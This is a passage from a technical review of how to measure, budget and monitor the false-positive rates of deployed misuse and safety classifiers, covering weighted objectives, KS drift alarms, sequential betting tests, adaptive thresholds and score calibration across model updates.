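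A budget hides these choices. A developer can set a limit of 1% on all negatives without deciding whether the false positives may fall mostly on security professionals, or how many fewer missed attacks would justify going up to 1.1%. The limit also doesn't reward reducing the FPR from 0.9% to 0.2%. A developer who sets weights has to make these decisions. Weights also avoid the sudden jumps of a hard limit, where a tiny change in a measured FPR can rule a classifier out. Kramár and colleagues tried hard limits for a while but gave them up because of these jumps.

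Weights do not limit the FPR, however. The thresholds that Kramár and colleagues chose gave their probes FPRs between 0.1% and 1.88% on ordinary prompts. A weight also has no effect if the relevant data are missing. They set the thresholds on validation data that contained no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 influenced only the final comparison of classifiers. A user or a regulator can check a promise to flag at most 1% of harmless messages much more easily than a claim to have minimised a weighted average.

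The two approaches can be combined. NormDetect blends a standard detector's score with that of a small classifier trained for each section. Cui and colleagues weighted the small classifier to catch as much AI text as possible while keeping the FPR at or below 0.5% in every part of the training data. That limit is half of the 1% they allow in the final test, which leaves some room for the FPR to rise if the population changes between training and use.

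## Checking whether an estimate still holds over time

An FPR estimate applies to the negatives, classifier and threshold that the operator used, and any of these can soon change. New users or features can bring new kinds of harmless message. If a chatbot starts accepting whole code repositories, its inputs become much longer, and length alone sharply raised the FPR of some of the probes Kramár and colleagues tested. The classifier may also change. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, which scores text and images for several kinds of harm, and warns that customers' rules based on those scores "may need recalibration over time".

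### What a rise in the flag rate means

The flag rate is the easiest quantity to monitor because measuring it requires no labels, but a rise has two possible explanations. Suppose a filter that used to flag 1,000 of every million messages starts to flag 2,000.

| Per million messages | Before | After, if positives are more common | After, if the FPR is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 250 | 1,250 | 250 |
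| False positives | 750 | 750 | 1,750 |
| FPR | 0.075% | 0.075% | 0.175% |
| Share of flags that are false | 75% | 37.5% | 87.5% |

Reviewers can tell the two cases apart by labelling a random sample of the new flags. In a sample of 50, they would find about 19 false flags in the first case and 44 in the second, and chance would usually change either number by only a few. This works only if they apply the policy as strictly as before.

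The FPR can also change while the flag rate stays steady. If 250 new false positives replaced the 250 true positives, the flag rate would stay the same, but the FPR would rise from 0.075% to 0.1%. For a filter whose flags were 90% correct, the FPR could rise tenfold in this way. Labelling a few flags regularly is therefore worthwhile, even when nothing seems to have changed.

### Comparing recent scores with a reference window

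Labels take time, so operators also use monitors that look only at the classifier's scores. Leong tested a common design on four safety classifiers. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, while Text-Moderation and a fine-tuned version of the model DeBERTa are about a hundredth of that size. The monitor works as follows:

1. Store the scores of the first 100 inputs as a reference window.
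2. After each new input, take the latest 100 scores.
3. For every possible score x, find the share of recent scores at or below x and the share of reference scores at or below x. The largest difference between these shares is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic.
4. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a set level.

If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 60% of the recent scores are, the KS statistic is at least 0.3. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest value in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

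Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as known jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. Half of the 800 runs used windows of 100 scores, and half used windows of 200. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run. Leong counted a run as a success only if the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream with no change. By this measure, 86.8% of runs succeeded. With windows of 100 scores, the successful alarms came about 40 prompts after the change on average. The share of unchanged streams with a false alarm ranged from 2% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa.

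The new prompts were mostly harmful, so the monitor was largely detecting a rise in prevalence, which does not affect the FPR. It could also miss a large rise in the FPR. If a filter's FPR went from 0.05% to 5%, that rise alone would create a difference of only about 0.05 at the filter's threshold, below Leong's alarm levels for DeBERTa of 0.19 and 0.29, which depended on the size of the reference. A KS alarm is therefore a reason to label some flags, but the absence of one is little evidence that the FPR is unchanged.

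False alarms would also be more frequent on a busy service. The published rates are for streams of 500 prompts, and a million messages a day would make 2,000 such streams. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per stream, that is about 40 false alarms a day.

Real traffic is more varied than the harmless prompts in these tests. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-positive rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%. Before this test, Leong removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing, on the assumption that those prompts weren't harmless. Some of them may have been false positives, which are the inputs that matter most when estimating this rate.

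Leong also warns that real traffic is correlated in time, because messages arrive in conversations and in spikes. The latest 100 messages may come from only a few people, so their scores can differ greatly from the reference even when the overall user population has not changed. Leong recommends sampling from independent sessions and using alarms to prompt human review rather than automatic action.

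### Sequential tests

Checking repeatedly makes false alarms more likely, even if each check is sound. If an operator tests for a change every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, assuming the tests are independent. Sequential tests avoid this problem by limiting the chance of a false alarm across all checks.

One kind of sequential test works like a series of bets that the FPR has risen. The operator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and updates it after each negative input:

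new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(x − μ₀))

Here x is 1 if the classifier flags the input and 0 otherwise, μ₀ is the highest acceptable FPR, and λ is the size of the bet. With μ₀ = 1% and λ = 4, a flagged negative multiplies the wealth by 4.96 and an unflagged one multiplies it by 0.96. If the FPR is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 1, so the wealth is not expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance of it ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks. If the FPR rises to 5%, the wealth will probably pass 20 within 100 negatives.

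When positives are rare, reviewers again have to label only the flagged inputs.

The guarantee requires the chance of a false flag to be at most μ₀ for each new negative, given everything that came before. Correlated traffic breaks this condition, because a user who has just received one false flag is more likely than others to receive another. Sampling one input per user at random would reduce the problem.

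A long quiet period also makes this test slow to react. After 1,000 negatives at an FPR of 1%, the wealth would typically be so close to zero that a jump to 5% would take nearly 700 more negatives to detect. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard remedy, starting a new bet with a wealth of 1 at every step and adding up the wealth of all the bets. The guarantee then covers the average time to a false alarm, which is at least 10,000 steps if the alarm level is 10,000.

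Their monitors also use past data to guess what is changing and adjust the bets to match. On three real datasets, including one from a hospital's AI note-taker, these monitors detected changes faster than monitors that always looked for the same kind of change. They needed a calibration set to estimate normal behaviour, and 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in their experiments. Thirty negatives are far too few to estimate an FPR of 1%, so an operator watching the FPR would do better to bet against a fixed maximum FPR.

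### Harmful and harmless changes

Many changes in traffic do not make a classifier worse. If more users start asking for recipes, the scores may change while the FPR stays the same or falls. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a monitor should ignore such changes and warn only when performance drops substantially.

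*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work. Its monitor tracks the average error since deployment and raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on that average exceeds an upper limit on the original error plus a tolerance. To monitor the FPR, an operator could apply the monitor to negatives only and count each flag as an error.

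One monitoring method reduces the human labelling needed by using prediction-powered inference to combine human labels with machine labels. In one test, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, with one human label and 15 machine labels at each step. The average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 when using human labels alone. The test used a lenient setting that allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm.

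Averaging over the whole period since deployment adds to the delay. If the FPR is 1% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 3%, the average takes 17 weeks to reach 1.5%. An operator who needs a faster warning could average over recent weeks only, but that average would be based on fewer labels.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) requires evidence that a classifier is accurate enough on user data before approving it. The method trains a second model on labelled data to predict, from the classifier's confidence, whether each answer is correct, and uses these predictions to estimate accuracy on the labelled test data and on unlabelled user data. It then tests the hypothesis that accuracy on the user data is worse by more than an allowed margin. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the verdict is "suitable"; otherwise, it is "inconclusive". A small sample therefore leads to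 no approval, whereas an ordinary monitor with too little data would raise no alarm.

In nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images, the filter never approved a classifier whose accuracy had dropped by more than three percentage points. A three-point margin is too coarse for most misuse filters. When positives are rare, accuracy is roughly one minus the FPR, so a rise in the FPR from 0.05% to 2% lowers accuracy by only about two points.

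The method also assumes covariate shift and depends on the second model's estimates being accurate for the new users. Pouget and colleagues suggest checking the estimates against a small labelled sample from those users and adjusting the margin. If the estimate is five points too high on user data and one point too high on test data, an allowed drop of three points becomes a required gain of one point in estimated accuracy.

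### Thresholds that adapt to human labels

An operator who is already labelling flags can use the labels to adjust the threshold. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, do this for a detector of inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. They call a familiar input positive, so their "false-positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector lets through. To limit false flags instead, an operator could reverse their method:

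1. Start with a very high threshold, so that the classifier flags almost nothing.
2. Label every flagged input and a random share of the others.
3. Estimate the FPR at each possible threshold, giving the randomly chosen inputs more weight to represent the ones nobody labelled.
4. Move to the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus a margin of error is within the budget, and repeat.

The labelled flags are enough to show that the current threshold is too low. Lowering the threshold requires the random sample, because labels on items that score above it can't be used to estimate how many negatives score just below it.

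In their experiments with a limit of 5%, leaving out the margin of error led to violations of the limit. With the margin, the system needed about 350 labelled unfamiliar inputs before it could safely let anything through unchecked. Because the margin has to hold for every threshold at all times, the number of labels needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the limit. A limit of 0.5% would take about 35,000 labels, whereas setting a single threshold at the highest calibration score takes about 600.

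The method's guarantee holds only while the distribution of unfamiliar inputs stays the same. To handle changes, the method uses only the most recent labels, and returns to the strictest threshold when even the lower confidence limit on the false-positive rate exceeds the allowed rate. Using fewer recent labels detects a change sooner but widens the confidence interval, so the threshold stays stricter than necessary. *ASAT* (2025) extends the method by also updating the detector's scores, but its guarantee still assumes a stable population and correct human labels.

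### Keeping score meanings stable across model updates

Retraining a classifier can change what its scores mean. If 0.1% of negatives scored above 0.9 before an update and 1% do afterwards, a rule that blocks everything above 0.9 will produce ten times as many false positives, even on the same traffic.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) converts each model's scores to a fixed scale. After each retraining, the new model scores a calibration set of negatives. The method ranks these scores, estimates the FPR at each one, and fits a curve so that a given FPR has the same converted score in every version. A converted score of 0.3 corresponds to an FPR of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1%, and 0.7 to 0.01%. Customers can therefore keep blocking at 0.5 even when the raw threshold changes.

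Berlin tested this on credit card transactions, using 59,706 legitimate ones to fit the curve and another 139,315 to check it. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the error expected from chance alone, given the size of both sets.

| Converted score | Target FPR | FPR on held-out data | Relative error | Typical chance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.053% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
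| 0.3 | 1% | 1.023% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7.2% | 49% |

All four errors are smaller than chance would typically produce, so another split of the data would probably give larger ones. The rate in the last row comes from only 13 transactions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. Berlin also reports that 24 of the transactions used for fitting share the highest score. If so, any threshold would flag all 24 or none, and the lowest possible nonzero FPR on that set would be 0.04%, which is hard to reconcile with the last row.

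The test used one model and a random split of one dataset, so it did not measure whether the FPR stays the same across a real update or over time. To expect that, one must also assume that legitimate traffic still resembles the calibration set. Berlin considers this reasonable in security, where attacks change quickly and ordinary behaviour changes slowly, but acknowledges that a change in legitimate behaviour would alter the FPR at every threshold. The assumption seems weaker for chatbots, whose harmless users keep finding new uses for them.

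Collecting new negatives for each update would help, but measuring a low FPR requires tens of thousands of them. The developer can instead reuse the old calibration set, which takes less work, as long as they keep it out of the new model's training data.

To find out whether a higher FPR comes from the update or the traffic, an operator can run both versions on the same recent negatives, each with its own threshold. A difference in FPR between them comes from the update. Running the old version on both old and recent negatives shows how much the change in traffic has affected the FPR.
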